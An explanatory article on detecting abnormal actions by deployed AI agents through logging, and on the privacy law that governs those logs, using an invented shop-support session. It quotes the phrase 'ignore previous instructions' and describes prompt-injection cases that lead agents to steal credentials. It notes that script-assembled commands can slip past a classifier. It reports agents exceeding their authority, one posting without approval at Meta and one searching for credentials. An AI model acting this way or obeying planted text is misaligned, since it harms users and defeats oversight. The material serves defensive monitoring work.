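# Monitoring deployed AI agents for abnormal actions while protecting personal data

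## What an agent monitor watches and whose data it collects

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a payment system. An agent might e-mail a colleague or complete a financial transaction, to take two examples from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, describes this work as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes and updates the state. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

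An agent monitor is software that checks the record of an agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. It can do this after every step or once the task is over. In both cases it needs a detailed record, which contains a lot of information about the people whose mail, orders and payments the agent handled. Most design choices in agent monitoring are about the conflict between recording enough detail to catch problems and protecting these people's data.

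Demand for monitoring has grown as agents have become able to do more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, put the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or execute transactions directly, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. They argue that restricting an agent is no substitute for monitoring it, because restrictions only work against failures somebody predicted. This is a little too strong, since an agent with no payment tool cannot send a wrong payment, whatever the cause. But an operator who wants the agent to make payments has to give it that tool, and restrictions then cover only part of the risk.

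### One session of a support agent

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that handles 10,000 sessions a day. A session is one run of the agent, from the request to the end of the task. Each session uses the records of two customers on average, which makes 20,000 record uses a day. Ten sessions a day go wrong. These figures are invented for illustration.

One of the 10,000 sessions, also invented, goes like this:

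1. Ruth Hale writes in the shop's chat window that the lamp she sent her father arrived broken. She gives the order number, 48213, and asks for her money back.
2. The agent calls the order-lookup tool with that number.
3. The tool returns the order: one lamp, €64, Ruth's e-mail address, the last four digits of her card. Then come the delivery details, which are her father's. They give Martin Hale's name, street address and phone number, and a note for the courier that he is in hospital until Thursday and the parcel should go to a neighbour.
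4. The agent calls the refund tool: order 48213, €64, back to the original card. The call runs under the staff account of Tom Birch, the support clerk whose queue the agent works through. The tool returns a confirmation.
5. The agent calls the e-mail tool, which sends Ruth a message that the refund is on its way.

The agent made three tool calls here. A tool call is one action by the agent and consists of the tool's name and the arguments (an order number, an amount, an address). The tool then sends back a tool response. The trace is the stored record of all these steps.

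Traces vary widely in how much they record. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a defence that blocks tool calls outside the range of known legitimate runs, models the trace as $\tau = (u, c_1, \dots, c_n)$, where $u$ is the user's prompt and $c_i$ is the $i$-th tool call. It also tracks where each argument came from. In Ruth's session, the order number came from her own message and the €64 from the order lookup. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a detector for systems in which several agents work together, assumes a much fuller trace that includes the model's plans and reasoning, the inputs and outputs of every tool, the messages between agents, and system events such as retries and timeouts. Martin's hospital stay appears in a trace that keeps tool outputs, but not in one that holds only the prompt and calls.

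Engineers separate a step's metadata (tool name, time, size, status) from its content (the text of requests, arguments, tool responses and reasoning). For example, the courier's note is content, while the fact that the lookup succeeded in 0.2 seconds is metadata.

### Three people in one trace

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ruth's session holds such data about three people, and the law protects each of them.

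Ruth, the user, appears in her own words in step 1, as a customer record in step 3, and as the payee and addressee in steps 4 and 5. She at least knows that she contacted the shop.

Martin never did. His details are in the trace because a tool response included them with the ones the agent needed. The most sensitive fact in the session is that he is in hospital, and the refund did not depend on it. Third parties like Martin are the hardest group to protect, because nobody in the conversation names them and the operator may not know their data is there until somebody reads the tool response.

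Tom is the employee the agent works for. Step 4 includes his staff account, so a year of traces also shows which refunds were issued in his name and when. When a company uses an agent internally, the user and the employee are often the same person, and in that case the trace also contains that person's questions and half-formed ideas.

Dehghantanha lists the private data and internal documents an agent can reach among the things attackers want from it. A full trace also creates a security risk, because it copies much of that material to a second place that needs defending.

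### Signatures and baselines

Software can check a trace for problems in two ways. The first is to compare the trace with signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks or faults. A signature for the shop might be the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in a tool response, or the address of a website that has served malware. The second, anomaly detection, is to learn a baseline of normal behaviour from past sessions and flag any departure from it. Such a departure is called an anomaly, whether or not it is harmful.

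Anomaly detection goes back to a model of intrusion detection that Dorothy Denning published in 1987. Her model keeps a historical profile of each user of a computer system, compares every new audit record with the matching profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anything that does not fit. If an accountant who has opened twenty files a day for a year opens four thousand in one night, the system reports it, whatever the accountant's purpose. The model does not depend on any particular platform, system weakness or type of intrusion. Because it needs a history of every user's habits, anomaly detection has intruded on privacy from the beginning.

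Signatures take little compute to run, and the operator can see which pattern triggered an alert. But they are harder to use with agents, because an agent can cause the same harm in many ways. For example, it could reveal Martin's address to a stranger by e-mailing it, writing it into a comment on somebody else's order, or changing the contact address on order 48213 and resending the confirmation. The agent makes calls like these all day with ordinary-looking arguments, so a pattern broad enough to match every route would also match many legitimate calls.

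Agents that write code are harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks its coding agent's actions before they run. The agent can write a script that assembles a command and then run the script, so the text of the final call looks harmless. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to judge what the assembled command would do instead of how the call is written.

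Zhang and colleagues apply the argument to whole sessions. Early network detectors checked each packet of data on its own and missed attacks that only became visible over a long exchange, so later ones grouped packets into flows. An attacker can likewise spread a malicious task over several agents so that each step looks acceptable by itself. This counts more against checking single steps than against signatures, since a signature can describe a sequence, but someone has to write one for every sequence each time the operator adds a tool.

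Zhang and colleagues train their detector only on good sessions and expect unseen attacks to stand out when they "violate benign workflow regularities". But a customer who claims a refund for a lamp that is not broken produces a trace just like Ruth's, so no baseline will separate the two. The method also assumes a representative collection of good sessions, which means keeping records of thousands of people whose sessions had no problems.

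### One anomaly, four causes

The shop's agent sends a refund to a bank account instead of the customer's card. It has never done this before, so the session differs from the baseline and the detector raises an alert. There are at least four possible explanations.

Somebody may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in text that it reads, here perhaps in a delivery note. This is called prompt injection. Dehghantanha points out that the attacker need not be a user of the system, since controlling a web page, a PDF or the output of an outside service is enough. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 2025 case in which hidden text on a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details.

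An abnormal action may also be a simple error, such as the agent putting the wrong value in the payment field. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of errors agents make while carrying out tasks, lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions among the common ones, and notes that they often do not make the task fail immediately. The customer may get her money and never notice or report the error. The tool can also be at fault. *TraceAegis* (2025) includes inconsistent or implausible tool outputs, produced without harmful intent, as a source of anomalies.

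The agent may also have exceeded its task. For example, the customer's card might have expired, and the agent found an old account number in her file and used it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. One example from its incident log is a coding agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. Such cases are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile. Anthropic distinguishes them from a model pursuing its own goal, which it had not seen in practice at the time of the post.

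The last possibility is that the shop introduced bank refunds that morning and nothing is wrong. New products and unusual customer requests can also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues try to reduce them by learning several kinds of normal behaviour instead of one average. This helps when the behaviour already appeared in past sessions, but not when it started that day.

The cause of an abnormal action hardly matters when deciding whether to stop the payment, and Anthropic's classifier blocks the action regardless of cause. The cause matters a great deal afterwards, because it determines the response. After a hijack, someone has to find the planted text and every other session that read it. A fault needs a repair, an overreaching agent should probably lose a permission, and harmless new behavior belongs in the baseline. Detection may need only metadata, but to tell these causes apart,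 somebody usually has to read content such as the delivery note, the customer's file and perhaps the agent's reasoning.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A flagged session is one for which the detector has raised an alert. To find out how good a detector is, an operator runs it on sessions whose true state is known and counts. Take a test with 1,000 sessions (the numbers are again invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
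|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good sessions | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

If a detector flags 80 of 100 bad sessions and 9 of 900 good ones, its recall, the share of bad sessions it flags, is 80%. Some sources, including Anthropic, instead report the false-negative rate, the share of bad sessions the detector misses, which is 20% here. The false-positive rate, the share of good sessions it flags, is 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, which is 80 of 89, or about 90%.

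Prevalence is the share of all sessions that actually went wrong. It is 10% in the test and 0.1% (10 in 10,000) in the shop. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they stay the same in the shop as long as its sessions resemble those in the test. Precision uses both rows, so it is far lower in the shop, where bad sessions are a hundred times rarer.

All these counts are for one threshold. Most detectors give each session a score and flag those above a threshold, so moving the threshold changes the counts. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. Pairing each of the 100 bad sessions with each of the 900 good ones gives 90,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the bad session has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector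 gives 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator cannot use it alone to work out how many alerts to expect.

### The exposure at Meta

In March 2026, Jyoti Mann reported in The Information, based on internal communications and an incident report, that an agent had set off a major security alert at Meta. An engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to Landymore in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The company confirmed the incident and maintained that "no user data was mishandled".

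Srikumar and Nguyen shorten this to an agent that exposed the data for two hours before anyone caught it, which omits an employee's part in the incident. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. Meta has an interest in saying so, but Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which both draw on The Information, also report that an employee carried out the agent's advice.

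Nobody attacked anything, so a monitor would have had no attack signature to match, and a forum post is an ordinary call. The unusual part was that the agent posted without approval. A detector could have flagged this if approvals normally came first and the trace recorded them, and an alert at that moment would have come before any data were exposed. The bad advice would have been harder to detect, because wrong technical advice looks much the same in a trace as good advice. A person made the change that exposed the data, outside the agent's session, so for those two hours Meta depended on its ordinary access controls and logs.

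A trace of that session would also identify the engineer who used the agent and, through the forum thread, probably the colleague who trusted it. Meta's spokesperson said the trouble would have been avoided "had the engineer that acted on that known better". A company that keeps such records to catch misbehaving agents can use them just as easily to find an employee to blame.

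## Setting the purpose, the legal ground and the responsibilities

A company's right to search its agent's traces for an employee at fault depends largely on the purpose and legal ground it established before it started recording. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a specific purpose and a legal ground before it collects personal data, and to tell people about both. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. A company that switches on full logging and looks for a justification a year later has been breaking the law for that year, even if the logs prove useful.

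Most of these duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In Ruth's session, that is the shop. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. One part of it, *Data protection and privacy risks*, notes that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors but remain responsible for how they use personal information.

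### Four principles for a log

Purpose limitation requires the shop to name a specific purpose and not later use the data for anything incompatible with it. "Improving our services" would cover almost anything. "Detecting sessions in which the agent sends money or customer data to the wrong place, and finding the cause" is much better, because it excludes uses such as counting how many refunds Tom issues in an hour. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will set purposes broad enough to cover every potential operation. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, goes further and describes open-ended agents as a fundamental challenge to laws that depend on purpose limitation. That may be true of the agent's own work, but the log is an easier case, since the shop can decide what the log is for even when it cannot predict what the agent will do.

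Under data minimisation, the shop may process only the personal data it needs for that purpose. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, gives an example in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The shop's order lookup resembles the download because it returns the courier's note about Martin's hospital stay to an agent that needs only the price and the payment method. If the shop changes the lookup to leave out the note, the note never reaches the agent or the log, and nobody has to remove it later.

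Storage limitation requires the shop to delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them for the purpose. A shop that investigates every alert within two weeks would struggle to justify keeping the text of unflagged sessions for a year, unless another law, such as the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, requires the record.

The security principle covers the log as well as the customer database. Anyone at the shop who can search the log can find Martin's address there, even if they aren't allowed to look it up in the database. The AEPD lists breaches of confidentiality by the people who manage the logs as a separate risk, alongside data breaches and reuse for other purposes.

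### The legitimate-interest test

Consent is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data, but it works badly here. Martin is not in the conversation, so he cannot give it. Tom could sign a form, but regulators rarely accept that an employee's consent is freely given when the employer asks for it. For most private operators, that leaves legitimate interest. The GDPR's preamble recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and the AEPD applies the same idea to the security processing that comes with an agent.

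An organisation that relies on this ground has to pass a test in three steps. It names the interest, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and checks that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. For the shop's security monitoring, a written assessment could look like this:

1. **Purpose.** The shop wants to detect sessions in which its agent sends money or customer data to the wrong place, stop them and find the cause. About ten sessions a day go wrong.
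2. **Necessity.** A spending limit on the refund tool prevents large wrong payments, but it does not reveal a hijacked agent that stays below the limit. To notice unusual behaviour, the shop needs the tool names, times, amounts and status codes of every session. It needs the text of a session only after an alert. It does not need courier notes at all.
3. **Balancing.** Ruth would expect a shop to record her refund and check it for fraud. Martin does not know the record exists and Tom cannot avoid it, and both facts count against the shop. On the other side, a hijacked agent could disclose Martin's address or issue false refunds in Tom's name, so the monitoring protects them too. The shop replaces names with codes, restricts access, bans any use in performance reviews, and informs customers and staff.

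This version probably passes, but its second step is the weakest. Nobody knows which sessions the detector will flag, so the shop has to keep the text of all 10,000 until the detector has run. If that takes minutes, keeping the text for a few hours is easy to defend. If the shop runs its detector only once a month, it has to keep the text of about 300,000 sessions to catch about 300 bad ones, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it doesn't run the detector more often.

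The safeguards in the third step are important. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. The law firm Reed Smith writes in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* that controllers that filter and pseudonymise data and offer opt-outs are significantly more likely to satisfy the balancing test. The same test applies to logging, although logging is a different activity from scraping.

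An operator that passes the test still needs an exception to process data about Martin's hospital stay, because health data belong to the GDPR's special categories. An organisation may process these only if it also meets one of a short list of exceptions, and a general interest in security is not among them. The Reed Smith summary of the scraping guidelines suggests some tolerance for sensitive data that a controller picks up incidentally, provided that it has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. An operator could argue the same for logs, but only by analogy from a draft. Removing the courier's note from the lookup is much safer.

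### The same logs, used for something else

Suppose that after six months the head of customer service asks for the traces to rank the support clerks. Running an efficient team is a legitimate interest, so the request passes the first step. It fails on necessity, because the shop can already count closed tickets and a team leader can review a sample of cases. The traces are also a poor measure of Tom's work. The agent issued the refund in Ruth's session under his account, so a ranking would credit or blame him for the agent's decisions. The balance changes too, because a record that the shop introduced to protect Tom from a faulty agent would now affect his pay, after the shop told him it would not.

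Using the logs to train a general-purpose model fails for similar reasons. Better products are a legitimate aim, but the shop could train on invented sessions or on text without personal details. It would also be very hard to remove Martin's details from a trained model, though they are simple to delete from a log. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reports that several technology companies planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, but dropped the plans after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. The Commission considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and incompatible with the GDPR.

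Ruth was writing to the shop, so her support chat is less private than a personal mailbox, and the statement does not decide the shop's case. But the Commission's concern about people who don't know that an agent is handling their data applies directly to Martin.

Training the anomaly detector on past sessions is the one kind of training that belongs to the original purpose. The shop should state in the assessment that it does this, because the claim "we do not train on your data" would otherwise be false.

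### When to carry out an impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written study of how a processing operation will affect people and how the organisation will reduce the harm. The GDPR requires one before the processing starts if a high risk to people is likely. The AEPD considers agents a new technology but does not think that every use of one requires an assessment. Whether one is required depends on the task and the kind of agent. An organisation that has already assessed the task should review that assessment when it brings in an agent.

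The EU regulators' joint guidelines of 2017 list nine warning signs and advise an assessment in most cases where two are present. The shop shows at least four: it monitors people systematically, it works on a large scale (20,000 record uses a day), it uses new technology, and some of the people in the record are its own employees, whom the guidelines treat as vulnerable because they can hardly object. Health data in the courier notes would add a fifth. A shop like this should assume that it needs the assessment, though a developer who tests an agent on three invented customers does not need one.

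If the assessment still finds a high risk after all the safeguards, the shop has to consult the regulator before it starts. It also has to revisit the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the agent gets access to a new tool that returns medical or bank records.

### What the Spanish and UK regulators say about agents

The AEPD published its guidance in February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, called the AEPD the first European data protection authority to produce such elaborate guidance on agents. The AEPD distinguishes the memory an agent uses for its work from the logs that record what it did. According to the guidance, these logs protect people by helping to audit actions, trace data and deter abuse, but they become "hyper-surveillance" when they store more about users than privacy and cybersecurity require.

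The AEPD is particularly worried about components that several tasks share. Suppose the shop uses one language model for customer support and for sorting job applications. If Ruth once applied for a job there, the model's log connects her application with her broken lamp, although no single task needed both. The AEPD recommends that a shared component record only where a request came from and what type it was. Any content that is kept should go into a separate log for each task. The AEPD also advises limiting user records in general to what is needed for traceability and security, using pseudonyms, and setting expiry dates.

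Elsewhere in the same guidance, the AEPD calls for much more extensive logs, covering the information that all reasoning processes handle, the sources they accessed and the services they used, including inputs and outputs. One aim it gives for this traceability is control over employees who use the agent, to prevent abuse and bias. An operator could quote this passage to defend a complete trace with Tom's name on every line, or the warning about hyper-surveillance to defend keeping almost nothing. The passage and the warning are compatible if the log records which kinds of data went where and leaves out most of the text. The AEPD does not specify this approach in its guidance, which it describes as an introductory study.

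The ICO treats logs mainly as a governance tool. It suggests that organisations may need a separate monitoring system, possibly another agent, to read the logs and intervene. It also doubts whether organisations can effectively monitor a growing number of agents. Its most useful point for the shop is about "invisible processing", where people do not know that an organisation is handling their information and so cannot exercise their rights. An organisation that gets a person's data from someone else has to inform that person within a reasonable period. For Martin, a link to the privacy notice in the delivery message would be an easy way to do this.

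People can also ask for a copy of their data. The AEPD expects agent systems to handle such requests for logs too, including users' prompts. Making the logs searchable by person helps the shop answer Ruth's request, but it also makes it easier to build a profile of her.

Regulators in other countries are also working on the subject. Egemenoglu's *Approaches Of Turkish And International Authorities To Agentic AI* (2026) describes guidance in which the Turkish authority warns that an operator may have to reassess its legal ground continuously as an agent moves through a task. In September 2026, the Irish regulator published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on five years of supervising AI. Woollacott wrote in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026) that the regulator expects more cases involving agents.

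Two more detailed texts have been announced. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the European Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. In the UK, the ICO's William Malcolm announced guidance on agents for spring 2027 in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026). In the meantime, an operator has to apply the test to its own logs, since neither the AEPD nor the ICO works through it for an agent monitor.

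### Staff who work through agents

The right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights also protects Tom. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007, confronted him with 45 pages of transcripts, including intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts sided with the company.

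The Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, that those courts had failed to protect his private life. Bărbulescu knew that personal use was forbidden. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him in advance how far the monitoring went, and that it might read the content of his messages. The judgment sets out what a national court should check:

- whether the employee had clear notice before the monitoring began
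- how far it went, including whether the employer looked at the flow of messages or at their content, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- what reasons the employer had, with weightier ones needed for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards were in place

The judges' distinction between flow and content is close to the one engineers make between metadata and content. The shop can therefore fairly easily justify logging the time and type of each tool call under Tom's account, but it needs a better reason, such as an alert on that session, to read what he typed to the agent. A sentence in the staff handbook that "the company may monitor its systems" is probably not enough notice. Before the agent goes live, the shop should tell Tom that traces carry his account name, who can open them and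 what the shop will not use them for.

In some countries the employer also has to involve staff representatives. German law gives the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. This covers an agent log with Tom's account in it, so a German shop with a works council needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it switches the log on. French employers have to inform and consult the staff committee. This takes time, but both sides benefit, because a ban on using the traces for performance reviews is much more credible in a signed agreement that the works council can enforce than in a policy that management can rewrite.

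### Who holds which part of the record

So far the shop has looked like the only party with a record, but several companies usually hold a piece of each session. A processor is a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. In a typical arrangement, the pieces of Ruth's session would end up as follows:

| Party | What it holds | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, which deploys the agent | The full trace, if it keeps one | Controller |
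| The model provider | The prompts and outputs, including tool responses | Processor for the shop, controller for any use of its own |
| The payment company | Amount, card, time and result of the refund | Often a controller for its own records |
| The e-mail service | Ruth's address and the message | Processor |

The model provider receives more personal data than many operators expect. The agent software sends each tool response back to the model, which needs it to choose the next step. If the lookup returns the courier's note, the provider therefore receives the news that Martin is in hospital, even if the shop deletes it from its own log a second later.

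The contract with the provider therefore matters as much as the shop's own settings. The AEPD treats an outside service that receives personal data for the shop's task as a processor. It notes that the provider may also want the data for its own purposes, such as retraining models or security. These uses can be lawful, but they need their own justification, and the shop has to check for them before signing and again when the terms change.

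This division also makes monitoring harder. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-4, collects the problems that practitioners report. Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found that the main barrier to checking that a system runs reliably was fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure. Each company sees only its own part, so somebody has to combine the parts before a failure becomes visible. In Ruth's case, a wrong refund might only show up when the shop compares its trace with the payment company's record.

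Rao and colleagues also list privacy as a barrier. One participant asked how to establish reliability by reviewing logs "in a privacy preserving manner", but the report recommends no method. They cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. They also quote the claim that companies cannot legally share activity logs containing personal data without consent. That claim is too strong under the GDPR, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and a processor can return the shop's own data to it under their contract. The findings list what practitioners find difficult but do not measure how often fragmented logs cause people to miss faults.

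### How US law differs

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American shop can usually keep a log without a legal ground in the European sense, unless a particular statute forbids it. Health and financial data have their own federal rules, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Wiretapping law may also apply to a chat window like the one Ruth used. The federal statute generally allows recording if one party consents, but California and several other states require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent.

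Employees in the United States have less protection than in Europe. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but does not require the monitoring to be proportionate. California comes closest to the European model, since its privacy act covers larger companies' employees as well as their customers and limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

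### The case for more monitoring

Arguably, an operator who monitors too little threatens privacy more than one who monitors too much. An agent that e-mails Martin's address to a stranger has already violated his privacy, and without a monitor it may do so again the next day. The ICO similarly warns that reduced oversight can let harms persist for longer before anyone notices them. The GDPR requires a controller to report a serious data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but that does little for Martin if the shop never finds out. A single wrong disclosure can also be very dangerous. In October 2026 the UK regulator announced a reprimand for Staffordshire Police, who had disclosed a domestic abuse victim's home address to the alleged abuser.

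About 20 of the shop's 20,000 daily record uses belong to sessions that went wrong. The other 19,980 belong to sessions without a fault, and a full log copies those people's data as well. The AEPD distinguishes between the risk of a leak from the log, which may never happen, and the intrusion of recording everything a person writes, which is certain from the first day.

The argument for monitoring is a convincing reason for a shop to keep some record rather than none. It is a much weaker reason to keep more text, because the extra text protects people only if it helps catch sessions that the shop would otherwise miss. The shop can test this by running its detector on past faults with and without each field.

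## Choosing what to record

The shop has to know which fields it could record, and whose data each one contains, before it can run its detector with and without a given field. It can record a session at four levels of detail: metadata, tool-call arguments, tool responses and the model's reasoning. Each level is generally more intrusive than the one before, although a single tool-call argument can be more sensitive than a page of reasoning.

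### Four levels of logging

A metadata log of Ruth's session has one line for each of the three tool calls, with the tool's name, the time, the status and the length of the response. This is enough to detect an agent that looks up 400 orders in one session, repeats a failing call for an hour or issues a refund without looking up the order. The log contains nothing about Martin, but it reveals Tom's working hours if it includes his account, and it identifies Ruth if the shop can trace the session number to her order.

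Metadata rarely reveal a problem if the agent uses its usual tools in the usual order. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks the agent OpenClaw to summarise a software project's reported issues. Instructions hidden in one issue make the agent read a file of cloud credentials, send the contents to an outside server and delete the project's history. The logs contain only legitimate-looking tool calls.

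The arguments would show which file the agent read and where it sent the contents. In the shop, they would show a refund of €640 instead of €64, or a confirmation addressed to a stranger. They mostly contain data about the people the agent acts on, such as Ruth's e-mail address, but the text of an outgoing e-mail is also an argument and can mention anyone.

A tool call's arguments are hard to judge without context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by seven elements: the chain of people and agents whose authority it uses, the operation, the target, the arguments, the permitted scope, the session, and the evidence of where the request came from. For example, a €64 refund is correct only if the order cost €64 and the request came from Ruth rather than from text that somebody planted in a delivery note.

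Tool responses supply much of this context. Without them, the shop cannot find planted instructions or recognise when an agent is acting sensibly on false information, such as a lookup that returned another customer's order. But tool responses also bring Martin's details into the log. The shop should treat Ruth's message with the same caution, since she can write anything in it.

The model's reasoning is the text it produces before it acts. It can help explain why the agent used an old account number, for example because a card had expired or a note contained an instruction to use it. Without the reasoning, the shop would miss a harmful plan that the agent considered and dropped, or a bad reason for issuing a correct refund. But the reasoning repeats personal data from the other levels and can add guesses, for example that Martin must be seriously ill. The shop would then be storing an unchecked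 guess as a record about him.

### How much the text adds to detection

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse detection is without the text of tool calls. The study covers tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software. It uses the calls' arguments and responses but not the model's reasoning.

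Zavrak turned each session into a graph in which every tool call is a node. One kind of link joins consecutive calls. Another joins two calls if text from the earlier response appears in the later call's arguments, as the order number might in Ruth's session.

In the metadata version, each node holds the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text, and identical texts always have the same hash. In the content version, each node holds two sentence embeddings, one for the arguments and one for the response. Each embedding is a list of 384 numbers that a small language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

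The main data came from RAS-Eval, a collection of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It included 605 good sessions from eight language models and 3,797 attacked sessions, all from one model, glm-4-flash. The attacker changed the arguments in 7% of these attacked sessions, the tool responses in 11% and both in 82%.

Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, tuned them on 10% and tested them on the remaining 20%, so that no task appeared in both training and testing. For comparison, some detectors also went through a random split, which divides the sessions without regard to their tasks. The AUROC was as follows:

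| Input | Detector | No shared tasks | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph network | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content embeddings | Graph network (GAT) | 0.891 | 0.992 |
| Content embeddings | Graph network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | not reported |
| Pooled content embeddings | Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 | not reported |

Pooling averages the embeddings of all tool calls in a session and also takes their maximum, which discards the graph. The tree model still did best, and a simple logistic regression on the same pooled embeddings matched the best graph network at 0.917. The useful information was therefore mostly in the text, and the links between calls added little.

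The metadata score of 0.898 is misleading. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so a detector can learn to identify the task from the tool names and predict the result from how sessions of that task usually turned out. The hash probably helped too, since it lets a detector recognise an exact argument from training. With 3,797 attacked sessions and only 80 tasks, a random split puts sessions similar to most test sessions into the training set. The score fell to 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks and varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. Operators reading a vendor's test results should ask whether the test tasks also appeared in training.

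The gap between metadata and content may be smaller in practice. Every attack in RAS-Eval changed arguments or responses, so the data favoured detectors that read them. The metadata also left out times, error codes and the number of records returned. Zavrak reports no tree model trained on metadata alone, so the rise from 0.640 to 0.975 reflects both a richer input and a better detector. The comparison between graph networks is fairer, and there the content added 25 to 28 percentage points.

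The content score may also be too high. All the attacked sessions came from glm-4-flash, while the good ones came from eight models. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector could have partly learned glm-4-flash's writing style. The results were much weaker on ATBench, a set of 1,000 curated sessions with subtler attacks and typically two or three tool calls. The best tree model reached only 0.784 there. Ruth's session, with three calls, is closer in length to the ATBench sessions.

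All these detectors learned from sessions labelled as good or attacked. A graph network's AUROC on RAS-Eval fell from 0.944 to 0.800 with a tenth of the labels, and to 0.584 with a hundredth. A tenth is still several hundred labelled sessions, most of them attacks. A shop with ten bad sessions a day, some of which it never discovers, would need months to collect that many.

### When leaving out text is costly

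Leaving out the text can make a detector worse, but how much worse depends on the anomaly. It makes almost no difference when detecting an agent stuck in a loop, because the repeated calls appear in the metadata. Zavrak cites another detector that found up to 98% of silent failures using 16 features of the whole trace. That result comes from different data, so it doesn't contradict the 0.640, but it suggests that some faults can be detected without reading much text.

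Recording only metadata weakens detection much more when a tool returns a false answer of normal length, since the metadata may not change at all. In one run of the GraphSAGE detector, which used content, Zavrak found that it caught 82% of attacks that changed only the responses and 87% of attacks that changed both responses and arguments.

The detector caught 21 of the 57 attacks that changed only the arguments, a recall of 37%. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding. A refund to the wrong account is this kind of change, so the shop could record the text of all 10,000 sessions and still miss most of these cases if it relied on a detector like this one.

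An operator can use content without storing all of it. Zavrak is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that metadata may be the only viable option for operators who cannot inspect content.

### Using the text without keeping it

The shop could record typed fields. Each accepts only a fixed kind of value, such as a number or a yes or no, so it can't hold a courier's note. Useful examples are "recipient outside the company", "refund goes to the original card" and "e-mail goes to the address on file". A gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through, makes these comparisons and records only the answers. If the agent sends Ruth's €64 to an unfamiliar account, the refund field changes from yes to no, even if the account number looks similar to the original.

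Another typed field could record where each argument came from, which the defence Agent-Sentry also tracks. An account number taken from a delivery note is a strong warning sign, and the log can record that source without storing the number or the note. Like signatures, typed fields cover only what somebody anticipated, although a detector can still learn which combinations of values are unusual.

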